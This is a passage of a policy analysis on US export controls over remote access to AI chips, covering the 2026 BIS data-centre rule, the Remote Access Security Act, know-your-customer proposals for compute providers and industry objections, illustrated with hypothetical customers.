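The rule is less clear about how to count several customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site. Each has about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have about 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds no clear answer in the rule on whether to add these amounts together. The rule refers to access for "companies" in the plural, which could support adding them, and a cautious data centre would probably do so.

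### How a supplier comes to "know"

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can have it even if its customer has admitted nothing. The 2026 rule goes further by specifying what suppliers must find out.

To sell to the Malaysian data centre that Northgate plans to use, a server maker must be able to show BIS how the data centre checks its customers, including whether D:5 or Macau persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. The seller must therefore check the data centre, which must check Northgate. According to the preamble, the ownership checks are meant to stop companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

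The ownership question is broader than the licence test. A Brazilian company with a minority investor in Beijing would have to disclose the investor, but its ultimate parent might still be in São Paulo. However, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that the rule may consider control as well as ownership when identifying the ultimate parent. Applying the test would then be harder than searching a company register, which would weaken one of the main arguments for the test.

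If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, that is a red flag under the rule. The server maker is then presumed to have "knowledge" of a prohibited use unless it resolves the problem before going ahead. This shifts much of the burden of proof to the server maker. BIS can start by pointing to the unanswered questions, rather than by showing that Northgate is behind the order, and the server maker has to explain why it shipped anyway.

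The rule also covers customers of customers. According to its preamble, a data centre's non-D:5 customer can trigger the licence requirement by training models for a D:5 company, taking part in that training, or providing models to such a company. Ardósia Labs is Portuguese-owned, so BIS has no reason to restrict it on ownership grounds, and the rule does not cover it merely because its flaw-finding model could be dangerous. But if the data centre's chip supplier learned that Ardósia was training the model for a client in Shenzhen, the supplier could need a licence for its next shipment. Katten advises data centres to prohibit such use and resale in their contracts, and to reserve the right to audit customers and suspend or terminate their service. A data centre may therefore close a customer's account under its contract without BIS ever contacting the customer.

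### When installed chips need a new licence

A licence requirement that applied only on delivery would be easy to avoid. The Malaysian data centre could buy chips for local banks and offer them to Northgate six months later. The rule therefore treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same rack under the same owner. Anyone who possesses the chips, including a data centre that bought them second-hand, needs a licence before making the change.

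National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use needs authorisation, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on customer checks.

BIS can also tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence to send specified items to certain persons or destinations. After that, the company can't say that it didn't know. BIS could send such a letter if it suspected a data centre of secretly serving Northgate. But the letter has to concern a risk of the data-centre use that section 744.24 restricts, so BIS can't use it to stop just any training run that worries it. Ardósia would apparently be out of reach if it worked only for itself and had no D:5 clients.

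Data centres that already served D:5 or Macau companies on this scale got 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and points out that applying by then is not enough. A data centre could apply promptly and still have to stop serving its customer because BIS hadn't answered. The provision doesn't define "significant volume of compute power", though 12,000,000 TPP is the obvious reading. It says data centres that miss the deadline face "future export restrictions", so they might keep their current chips running but have trouble buying more.

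### Licences and the exception for recommender systems

The rule requires a licence for Northgate's 2,000 chips, and the usual licence exceptions, which let exporters skip an application, are not available. BIS reviews these applications case by case, while most direct sales to companies headquartered in D:5 countries still face a presumption of denial, as Katten notes. The rule is therefore easier on renting than on buying. This makes more sense if BIS values being able to switch off a renter, though a supporter of strict parity might see it as a mistake.

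Commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to rank or suggest products and content, have their own exemption. It applies only if the data centre provides the computing power exclusively for such a system and the supplier files a report with BIS. Programs that generate text, images or software don't qualify. BIS exempts recommender systems on the grounds that they do not pose the same national security threat.

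This exemption undercuts the idea that officials can look only at headquarters. The same 2,000 chips can rank videos one day and train a language model the next, so somebody has to know what the customer is running. Katten also found that the exemption contradicts the rule's preamble. Under the preamble, operators that serve recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, but the exemption seems to remove that requirement.

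### The older rule and its 50 percent test

In the preamble to the 2026 rule, BIS also reinterprets section 744.23(a)(3), the 2023 provision on chips "for an entity" from a D:5 country or Macau. It says those words cover chips for a data centre if such an entity buys them, directly or indirectly, or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. BIS claims that the provision always had this meaning, which lawyers dispute, and advises companies that violated it to disclose the violation voluntarily.

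A data centre has to check both a customer's total TPP and its share of the data centre's computing power, because the two sections cover different arrangements. If Northgate uses 400 of the 600 H100s in a small data centre, those chips provide about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold in section 744.24. But they are two-thirds of the total, so the arrangement fails the 50 percent test. If Northgate instead uses 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a larger data centre, it has only a tenth of the total but exceeds the threshold in section 744.24, with about 15.8 million TPP.

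The rule also restricts chips by destination. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence even if the data centre has no Chinese customers, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. But the limits on remote access still apply, so an American company with a data centre in Johor needs to know who Northgate's parent is.

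### Machines inside the United States

The new section would not stop Northgate from renting the same 2,000 chips in Virginia. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, and the regulations define a transfer within a country as a change within a *foreign* country. The provision on customer checks refers to the "foreign data center", and the preamble refers to data centres outside the United States. The National Law Review points out that a chip in an American data centre has not been exported.

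This gap is a problem for the argument that the rules for renting chips should match the rules for buying them. A model trained in Virginia is no less useful to a Shanghai company than one trained in Malaysia. The gap also favours American data centres over Malaysian ones that serve the same customer, even when American companies own the Malaysian ones.

A defender of the rule could answer that the US government has other ways to reach a provider in Virginia. Investigators can demand its records, and the Treasury can block a customer it has grounds to sanction. But Northgate has done nothing to justify sanctions, and the reporting duty in the 2024 draft never became final. The gap probably exists because BIS extended existing controls on the movement of chips to rented computing power, so BIS still needs a movement abroad, or something it can treat as one.

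### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act as a fourth category beside exports, re-exports and transfers, so BIS could require a licence for a cloud rental without first treating it as a transfer of chips. The bill would not impose any limit on its own. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that BIS would still have to write regulations specifying the items, customers and countries.

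The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0, and the full House passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026. The Senate version, published as U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, has the same title but is much narrower:

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export-control jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
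| Customers | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Services | Any network connection, including cloud computing | Infrastructure as a service only |
| Where the user is | Anywhere other than the item's location | Outside the United States and away from the item |

Either text would seem to close the gap in Virginia. American export jurisdiction includes items inside the United States, and both definitions depend on whether the user is in a different place from the machine. If Northgate's engineers in Singapore used chips in Virginia, that would be remote access under the House text, and also under the Senate text if Northgate counted as a person of concern through its Shanghai parent. The Senate text would not cover engineers who did the same work from an office in Oregon.

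IAPS thinks the Senate's list of services is too short. Northgate could switch from renting bare machines to using a managed platform, where the provider supplies the training software and the customer uploads its data. The Senate text does not cover this arrangement, known as platform as a service, even though the chips and the finished model might be identical. IAPS recommends adding such platforms but keeping the text limited to items on the Commerce Control List.

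The House wording also seems to cover software as a service, where a customer uses a finished program over the internet. IAPS warns that this could give BIS clear authority over foreigners' access to American AI models. It describes a letter in which the Secretary of Commerce told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to send or release its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. It was unclear whether that requirement covered people who only used the models online, but Anthropic shut off access as if it did. IAPS doesn't think Congress has to exclude such services, but wants Congress to specify what BIS could control.

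The difference in which customers the House and Senate texts cover may matter most for a company like Ardósia. In the House debate Michael Baumgartner, a Republican cosponsor from Washington State, described the bill as covering persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That matches the Senate definition, but the House text refers to "a foreign person", which includes a Portuguese company. It applies if the Secretary determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, and it does not require any past misconduct. Congress could therefore authorise rules broad enough to reach Ardósia while most of the bill's supporters were thinking about Tencent. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

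The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. The Senate version went to the Banking Committee in December 2025 and was still awaiting a vote at the end of July 2026, when Freshfields suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

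## The case for stopping a customer's training run before any misuse

Ardósia Labs, the Lisbon start-up with the flaw-finding model, has no record of attacks and no Chinese parent, so officials can't close its account on either of the grounds discussed so far. Supporters of restricting training in advance think this gap should be closed. If someone uses Ardósia's model to break into a hospital, closing the account afterwards will cut off the company's rented processors, but it won't remove the model.

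The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which ten thousand chips could train in about 17 days, would be a 200-gigabyte file if each parameter takes up two bytes. A 10-gigabit connection can copy that file in under three minutes, and one server with eight H100s can run it. Once the file has been copied, the government may have to deal with any number of people who need eight chips each, including thieves who never had a cloud account, rather than a single customer who needs ten thousand chips in one place.

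Cutting off a hacker's rented servers forces the hacker to find new ones, but a developer who loses an account after training a model doesn't have to train it again. The special measures in the 2021 order also require a "pattern of conduct", so the Secretary of Commerce would probably have to wait for more than one attack. On this view, the best time to act is before the run starts, when the customer doesn't have even a partly trained copy to take elsewhere.

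A later cut-off would still do some good. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) links the computing power used to run a model to how many copies can run and how fast. A fraudster who sends a million tailored messages a day needs a lot of chips and would suffer from losing them. But an attacker looking for one unknown flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use might need only one good copy for a week. The argument for acting early is much stronger for harms like this, which need few chips.

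A provider can prevent a customer from training a model by refusing to supply the chips. If a government instead let the training finish and restricted the export of the model's weights, it would have to rely on the customer not to make an illegal copy, which takes three minutes. Under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, for example, Ardósia might have trained its model in Virginia and then needed permission to take the weights to Lisbon.

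Supporters can also argue that stopping runs in advance would affect very few customers. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of $10^{26}$ operations takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, if the chips achieve 34% of their theoretical speed. This looks somewhat high, since the usual 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion operations per second gives roughly 38,000 chips on the same assumptions. Almost no ordinary business rents even the lower number.

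### What the proposals would let the government do

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed bank-style checks on customers whose computing reached a set threshold. The threshold could start at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached at the time. Egan and Heim expected training requirements to keep doubling every six to twelve months, which would mean growth of 8 to 64 times over three years. A threshold fixed in 2023 would therefore cover many more customers by late 2026. They wanted the government to review it regularly.

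Much of their scheme is identification and reporting. Providers would verify who owns each customer, ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and watch for usage that didn't fit the answer. They would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include directors with ties to a country of concern, large flows of data to or from one, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing power than leading models typically use. Ardósia, which has Portuguese owners and wants 8,000 chips, would probably match none of these.

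The government could also require providers to deny access, but on fairly narrow grounds. Egan and Heim suggested barring companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need licences for American exports, from using computing power above the threshold without a licence. If the government made the AI industry's voluntary safety commitments compulsory, providers could also check for safe development practices and cybersecurity before granting access. A customer with unclear funding might have to explain where its money comes from or lose access. This last idea comes closest to cutting off a customer that has done nothing wrong, though it still applies only if the customer fails to explain its funding.

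Egan and Heim rejected a blanket ban on Chinese access to the cloud and proposed no export controls beyond the Entity List. They wanted to use the checks to learn about the risks, then quickly apply further controls where necessary. If acting after training is too late, this approach is a problem, because a training run may last three months, while Commerce took three years just to publish draft rules under the 2021 order. The government would need to already have the power to stop a run when it received the first worrying report.

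Egan and Heim discuss two proposals from industry. Microsoft called for checks on AI computing customers. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, wanted the United States to limit use of its most advanced chips to organisations that agreed to minimum standards. Under Suleyman's proposal, Ardósia could lose access to the chips for rejecting the standards, whether or not officials thought its model was dangerous.

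Heim and colleagues went further in 2024, writing that there was "no explicit authority" requiring providers to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model (one at least as capable as the most advanced systems) that might later be used maliciously. They wanted the US government to create authority to halt training or deployment "in response to violations of set controls and safety standards", with a process for appeals and corrections.

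They compare cloud providers with airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny boarding under government rules. A provider might withhold computing power above a threshold until the developer proved it had notified the government or obtained approval. It might also pause a run that used more computation than the approval allowed. They also suggest milder steps, such as reducing the number of chips or fining the developer. The scheme would cover American developers as well as foreign ones.

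Under the main version of this proposal, the government would act on a finding that the customer had committed a violation. If Ardósia trained a model without a required licence, the government could stop it for that reason, without proving that the model would be dangerous. This partly answers the objection that a company like Ardósia has no rule it can follow to avoid being cut off, since it could apply for the licence and meet the conditions.

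Officials would still have to forecast what a model might do when deciding whether to grant a licence. Heim and colleagues suggest linking the new authority to risk assessments before training and before deployment. If officials refuse Ardósia a licence because of its risk assessment, they are stopping the run because of what the model might do. Under licensing, they make that forecast earlier, and the company can respond to it.

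The paper also suggests limiting the computing power for a suspicious workload while someone investigates, much as a bank may hold a payment for review. The provider wouldn't need to establish a violation first. This would suit Ardósia's case better than a permanent ban, because officials could ask about its plans before the model was finished. But if each chip cost $2 an hour, a hold that left 8,000 chips idle for ten days would cost $3.84 million.

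The Remote Access Security Act, as the House passed it in January 2026, is closer to a pre-emptive power than either paper's proposal. It requires only a finding of serious risk, so BIS could write a rule covering Ardósia's engineers in Lisbon when they use chips in Virginia. BIS could then stop the run by refusing a licence, even if Ardósia had not breached any safety standard.

### The training reports of 2023 and 2024

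Section 4.2(c) of the 2023 AI order directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report when a foreign customer made a deal to train a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The requirement would apply even if the customer wasn't under suspicion. Commerce tried to turn the order's description of these models into a workable test in section 7.308 of its 2024 proposed cloud rule.

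Section 7.308 would require a provider to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that resulted, or could result, in the training of such a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives a signed agreement to train the model as an example, so the duty could arise before training began. A transaction could also become reportable during a run, if changes in the training or new information about the model's abilities brought it within the definition.

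An American company might also invest in a foreign developer and pay partly in credits for computing power. If the investor has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a covered model, it must report the transaction, even though it has a financial stake in the developer. Heim and colleagues warn that close ties between a provider and a developer create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and they want extra outside scrutiny in such cases.

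The definition of a covered model had two parts. The first required the model to be able to "aid or automate" aspects of malicious cyber activity, such as finding software flaws, tricking people into giving away access, flooding a service with traffic, choosing targets or spreading disinformation. "Aid" is broad enough that a general chatbot that writes convincing emails might qualify.

The technical conditions in the second part were meant to narrow this. Commerce would publish them in separate rules and update them as technology changed. It said they might include the amount of computation used in pre-training, the main first stage of training. A provider would compare the customer's run with these conditions and not have to predict whether anyone would misuse the model.

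The AI order used a threshold of more than $10^{26}$ operations on large-scale infrastructure. If Ardósia's 8,000 chips each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, they would need almost a year to reach it. Ardósia could therefore train a specialised hacking model for several months and stay below the threshold. Commerce could have set a lower threshold, but the lower the threshold, the more harmless projects it would have covered.

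"Knowledge" meant much the same as in export law, and officials could infer it if a provider had deliberately avoided learning the facts. Commerce also asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a customer was training a covered model. Without one, an honest provider might know that Ardósia had rented 8,000 chips but not know what it was training.

The report had to identify the customer and disclose the training run. According to the preamble, providers would identify the customer using the details they collected in the draft's identity checks, such as name, source of payment and internet addresses. Commerce asked whether it should require anything else. It estimated that a report would take a provider about 20 minutes on average.

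Foreign resellers would have to send similar reports to their American provider, which would pass them to Commerce. The AI order also directed Commerce to make American providers bar foreign resellers that didn't report from supplying the providers' products. The reporting provisions therefore included a cut-off, but a reseller that reported Ardósia's run could keep supplying Ardósia.

### What officials could do after receiving a report

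Suppose Ardósia signs a contract for a run that meets the technical conditions, and the provider sends Commerce the required report, so officials know who the customer is and that a run is planned. They can compare Ardósia's internet addresses with those from past attacks, or call the company and ask about its safeguards. If they find evidence that Ardósia has used American servers for hacking, they can investigate it for a special measure.

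If they find nothing, the reporting duty doesn't let them stop the run. The draft would penalise a provider for failing to report a transaction when it knew or should have known about it. A provider that reported properly and then supplied all 8,000 chips would have met this duty. The report might still help investigators trace the model if someone misused it later, which Heim and colleagues count among the main purposes of keeping records. But tracing a dangerous model doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

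Another part of the draft came closer to a power over training. Commerce could assess how well a provider was running its customer identification programme, then "recommend remediation measures" against the risk of the provider's products being used to train a covered foreign-owned model. A provider that cared about its relationship with Commerce might treat the recommendation as an order, but the text doesn't give Commerce an express power to order the provider to stop a training run.

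After such an assessment, Commerce could also review a transaction under separate rules based on a 2019 executive order about technology supply chains. Those rules let Commerce prohibit some transactions, which is the closest the draft comes to a way of stopping the run. An administration might have tried to stop Ardósia this way, but the rules would have fit the case poorly. The 2019 order is mainly about technology that foreign adversaries supply to Americans, and here an American company is supplying a Portuguese one.

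### What the January 2025 revocation left standing

President Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised its draft, so providers never had to file the training reports. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind those reports, but the order had never included a power to stop Ardósia's run.

The 2021 order and the emergency powers behind it are still in force, and Commerce can still finish the rules on identity checks and special measures. Those rules would require a provider in Virginia to find out who owns Ardósia, but not to tell the government about the training run just because the model might be dangerous. To bring back that reporting requirement, Commerce would need either a new presidential instruction or an argument that some other power already covers it.

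The AI order also used the Defense Production Act, a law under which the government can require information from American industry. According to Heim and colleagues, this part of the order required AI developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests, and required companies with very large computing clusters to report the clusters' existence and location. The threshold for a cluster was $10^{20}$ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. Ardósia's 8,000 chips would not have reached that level, but a larger data centre that housed them might have. The revocation ended the order's directions on these reports too, although the Act itself remains in force.

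### One training run under every power

Suppose Ardósia rents 8,000 H100s from an American company in Virginia. Tests on an earlier version suggest the new model will have strong hacking skills, and the run is large enough to meet Commerce's technical conditions. Each later row changes one fact, except the last, which changes two. The column on special measures assumes Commerce has finished its rules and the 180-day wait is over. The last column shows whether the 2024 draft, if finalized, would have required a report.

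| Facts | Special measures under the 2021 order | Licence under the 2026 remote access rule | Blocking sanctions | Report under the 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese owners, clean record, chips in Virginia | No: no malicious activity | No: no D:5 or Macau parent, and no foreign data centre | No: no listed person | Yes, but the run can continue |
| Chinese parent | No: the parent is not evidence of hacking | No: the chips are in Virginia | No, unless Treasury has listed the parent | Yes |
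| Chips in a Malaysian company's data centre | No: the provider is not American | No licence for Ardósia's use, but new chips bound for Malaysia need one | No | No, unless the data centre resells American capacity |
| Earlier hacking by Ardósia | Yes, if it shows a pattern of using American cloud services for attacks | No | Yes, once Treasury lists Ardósia | Yes |
| Listed persons own at least 50% | No | No | Yes, at once | Yes, though the provider must end service anyway |
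| Chinese parent and chips in Malaysia | No | Yes, because the chips exceed 12,000,000 TPP | No, unless Treasury has listed the parent | No, unless the data centre resells American capacity |

As the first row shows, officials have no clear power to make the provider stop the training run, even if they know exactly what Ardósia is training. They can ask the provider to refuse Ardósia service, and it might agree. Ardósia could also lose its account if the Secretary acted against Portugal as a whole because of attackers there, but that decision wouldn't depend on what Ardósia was training.

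A Chinese parent does not necessarily bring Ardósia's training run under existing controls. Ardósia's chips come to about 127 million TPP, more than ten times the threshold in the 2026 rule. However, the National Law Review describes the rule as a control on computing power from foreign data centres, and these chips are in Virginia. The older catch-all controls might apply if the provider knew that the Chinese parent wanted the model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but having a Chinese parent doesn't prove such a use.

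Moving the chips to Malaysia brings in a different licence requirement, which covers advanced chips sent to Malaysia or transferred within the country, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS could therefore refuse a licence for chips that hadn't arrived, or perhaps grant one with conditions. If the chips were already there lawfully, renting them to Ardósia would probably not need another licence. WilmerHale describes the 2026 rule as a significant exception to BIS's older advice on cloud computing, so that advice still seems to protect the supply of computing power to a Portuguese company.

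Ardósia's use of the chips would require a licence if the company had a Chinese parent and the data centre were in Malaysia, but neither condition alone would be enough. The requirement doesn't depend on the model's hacking skills, so it would also apply if Ardósia were training a translation model.

If Ardósia had hacked before, the government could cut it off for the hacking, through a special measure or a Treasury listing. Either would also end Ardósia's training run, even if the run was harmless. The government couldn't use the evidence against Ardósia to stop another company with a clean record from training the same model.

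If Ardósia has a sanctioned owner, the result depends on which list the owner is on. If people on Treasury's blocking list together own half of Ardósia, the Virginia provider must end the service. If they own 40%, their ownership doesn't automatically block the company, and Treasury would need another reason to list it.

An owner on BIS's Entity List is a different case, because that list mainly restricts exports and the chips stay in Virginia. In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies that listed parties own by at least 50%, but it then suspended the extension until 10 November 2026 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Even with the extension in force, Ardósia's rental would apparently not be an export. Egan and Heim's proposal to deny large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List would have closed this part of the gap.

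Under either text of the Remote Access Security Act, BIS could require a licence if Ardósia had a Chinese parent company and its engineers worked from Lisbon. Only the House text could also cover Ardósia as it is, with Portuguese owners and a clean record.

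## The case against new government cut-off powers

Cloud companies and their trade groups had three months to comment on the cloud rule proposed in 2024. Eleven associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce and a Japanese electronics industry body, signed CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024). They argued that the rule's identity checks would barely inconvenience attackers and would take money from measures that work.

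Most of the filings focus on objections to the identity checks and contain much less about the power to close accounts. The two are connected because no special measure can start until the identity rules are in place. BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, accepts that a special measure may be necessary in rare circumstances. It wants the Secretary of Commerce to exhaust other options first, and to consider whether diplomacy has failed and whether customers would move to foreign clouds. Voci (2024), writing for the Chamber, asks the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order itself.

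### The cost of checking customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that checking a customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts and data centres, cites a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each review. For a provider with 1,000 new accounts a year, the top of the Bureau's range, checks would cost $39,000 a year by the Bureau's estimate and at least $500,000 at the banks' rates. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would also need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up its checks.

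The bank comparison probably exaggerates the cost. Some of those reviews took 210 days, which suggests the clients had more complicated ownership than somebody renting one server. Voci tells the government not to compare identity checks in banking and the cloud, although he then cites banks' large compliance teams as evidence of cost. But $39 looks too low for a customer with several layers of owners, and the coalition says the Bureau left out the cost of rebuilding sign-up systems.

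The number of checks may matter more, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking the American ones too. The coalition also thinks the draft's definition of infrastructure as a service could cover blog hosts. CCIA warns in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that providers would have to withdraw free services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic.

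The filings rely heavily on a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives, to argue that all this would add little security. The committee concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers and might enlarge the market for stolen identities. But it also said that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the trade-offs, so its conclusion is the judgement of people from an industry that would pay for the checks. Better evidence comes from Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that took over other people's routers and cameras, which no identity check at a cloud provider would have stopped.

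These costs count mainly against the checks. Searching existing records for one banned customer is cheap, though the ban is then easy to evade.

### Identity data from lawful customers

Privacy groups object to the records that providers would keep on honest customers. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warns that providers' large stores of personal data would attract hackers and government demands. Consumer Choice Center's *Commerce Comment Letter CCC on Required KYC for Cloud Customers* (2024) says that no government has applied bank-style checks to online services on this scale. BSA wants providers to keep these records for at most 90 days instead of two years.

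A person who runs a website critical of their own government has a good reason not to give a cloud provider their home address. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expects the greatest harm in repressive countries, because a provider that couldn't verify such a customer might have to refuse service. CCIA fears that foreign governments would demand the data from local resellers, or copy the rule to find dissidents and journalists. CCIA's concern is a forecast, because the American rule never took effect. Supporters of identity checks can point out that ransomware gangs steal personal records, so weaker enforcement also harms privacy.

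The reports on AI training also raise a problem under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally bars cloud providers from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. BSA says the draft ignored this restriction, and suggests that foreign customers report their own large training runs while the provider only checks that they have done so.

Voci proposes a narrower report covering only the amount of computing and the type of hardware. It would apply when a foreign customer used, for example, $10^{26}$ operations on export-controlled chips within three months. Ardósia's 8,000 chips would perform only about a quarter of that in the same period. The Chamber also wants to limit reports to customers from countries of concern, so Ardósia, a Portuguese company, would be exempt anyway. Under the industry's preferred version, officials would therefore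 receive no report on the customer that worries supporters of a pre-emptive power.

### Customers who leave for foreign clouds

Amazon Web Services told Commerce that the 2024 draft could drive customers to foreign providers or to less secure machines on their own premises (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). BSA thinks that even making customers wait for verification would help foreign competitors. It also warns that attackers who leave American clouds become harder for American investigators to identify or disrupt.

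These predictions come from companies that would lose the business. They seem more plausible for web-hosting customers, who can move in an afternoon, than for Ardósia, which needs 8,000 advanced chips in one place. Ardósia might find those chips at a foreign data centre, but they would probably be American designs, so BIS could still restrict them.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, has made a related argument that selling to Chinese companies increases their dependence on American technology, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The same report says leading Chinese AI laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia chips despite Beijing's push for domestic ones. That is evidence of dependence, but supporters of a cut-off can also cite it, because it means losing the chips would hurt those laboratories.

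Nvidia warned in July 2026 that the Remote Access Security Act could have "a material impact on our business", according to Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access*. This is evidence about Nvidia's revenue, not about harm to the United States. By late November, the company had shifted to supporting Congress's efforts to write the new remote access rules into law, according to the Russian magazine Profil's *Nvidia объявила об усилении контроля за использованием своих чипов*.

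### Retaliation by other governments

Other governments can punish American companies for Washington's restrictions. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that Beijing has threatened countermeasures over the 2026 remote access rule. An earlier case suggests that such pressure can start before a restriction exists. In the summer of 2025, as American lawmakers discussed location tracking for chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia's executives over suspected tracking features in its H20 chip.

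Europe would probably respond with regulation. Voci worries that Europeans would see identity checks as a new form of American surveillance, and that the checks would strengthen support for rules that keep data on European soil or exclude American clouds. But he also says European governments are already pursuing such policies. If they adopted stricter rules after a US cut-off power came into force, it would be hard to tell how much the power had contributed.

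### Using a broad power for other ends

Officials can use a power for purposes its supporters did not intend. Sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act talk about AI chips, but Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes that the House text would let BIS control a much wider range of technologies. These could include an ordinary web server in Virginia. If the Secretary decided that a foreign newspaper's use of that server "could pose a serious risk" to foreign policy, the use would seem to meet the definition of remote access, and BIS could write a rule requiring a licence.

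A trade dispute is a more likely occasion for a cut-off. In 2025 the Trump administration planned to let H20 sales to China resume under a US–China trade waiver, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Trade relations have therefore already affected chip controls, and access to rented chips could become another bargaining tool. Commerce has probably never imposed a special measure on cloud accounts, so neither side has a record of abuse or restraint to cite.

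CCIA warns that, under the 2024 draft, Commerce could revoke a provider's exemption from the identity checks at any time, without notice or appeal. A provider that had built its business around the exemption would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the Secretary of Commerce.

Nvidia separately objects to building the cut-off into the chip. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, called hardware kill switches a gift to hackers, since anyone who learned how to trigger one could use it. He compared such a switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. This is a good objection to hidden switches in hardware, but it does not apply to a provider that closes an account in the ordinary way.

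### How a provider suspends an account

Opponents would instead let providers police their own services. Cloud customers accept terms of service when they sign up. These terms normally forbid hacking, fraud and attacks on other networks, and they let the provider suspend or close an account that breaks the rules.

Many cases start when a victim sends the provider an abuse report with the internet address an attack came from and the time it happened. The provider looks up which account was using the address then. It may first forward the complaint to the customer, because a hacker could have taken over the customer's server. If the customer doesn't fix the problem, or the attack is serious, the provider suspends the account and decides later whether to close it.

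According to CCIA's joint letter, many providers already set requirements for opening accounts, analyse customers' behaviour for signs of risk, and stop suspicious activity before anyone complains. They can do some of this without reading a customer's files. For instance, a provider can see from traffic that a small account is suddenly contacting millions of addresses.

The associations want Commerce to build on these practices by making the exemption for abuse-deterrence programmes easier to get and keep. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on a "consortium" version of such a programme, through which providers might qualify for the exemption.

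The main advantage of leaving cut-offs to providers is speed. In the earlier example, Halden Data's first provider could close its account on the day investigators traced the attack, while the government needed until at least October. The provider also doesn't need new legal powers or a file on every customer.

But Halden opened accounts elsewhere. Providers differ in how hard they look for abuse, and an attacker only has to find one that doesn't look hard. Voci concedes that small providers often can't afford tools to detect fraud and analyse logs, and adds that legal and reputational worries may discourage them from looking at all.

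The customer may also have no appeal. In their filings, CCIA and the Chamber object that providers can't appeal the loss of an exemption, but neither asks for the same protection for a customer whose provider closes its account. A government cut-off is hardly better on this point, because the 2024 draft gives the customer no hearing before a special measure.

Contract terms would also do little about Ardósia. Training a model that finds software flaws is not an attack, and BSA says many providers limit their own access to customers' data, so a provider may not know what Ardósia is training. It could still decline the business, but it would lose the rent on 8,000 chips without knowing whether its suspicion was right.

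### Anthropic's bans and Nvidia's limits

In November 2025 Anthropic, which sells access to its AI model Claude, disclosed that attackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. It had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations.

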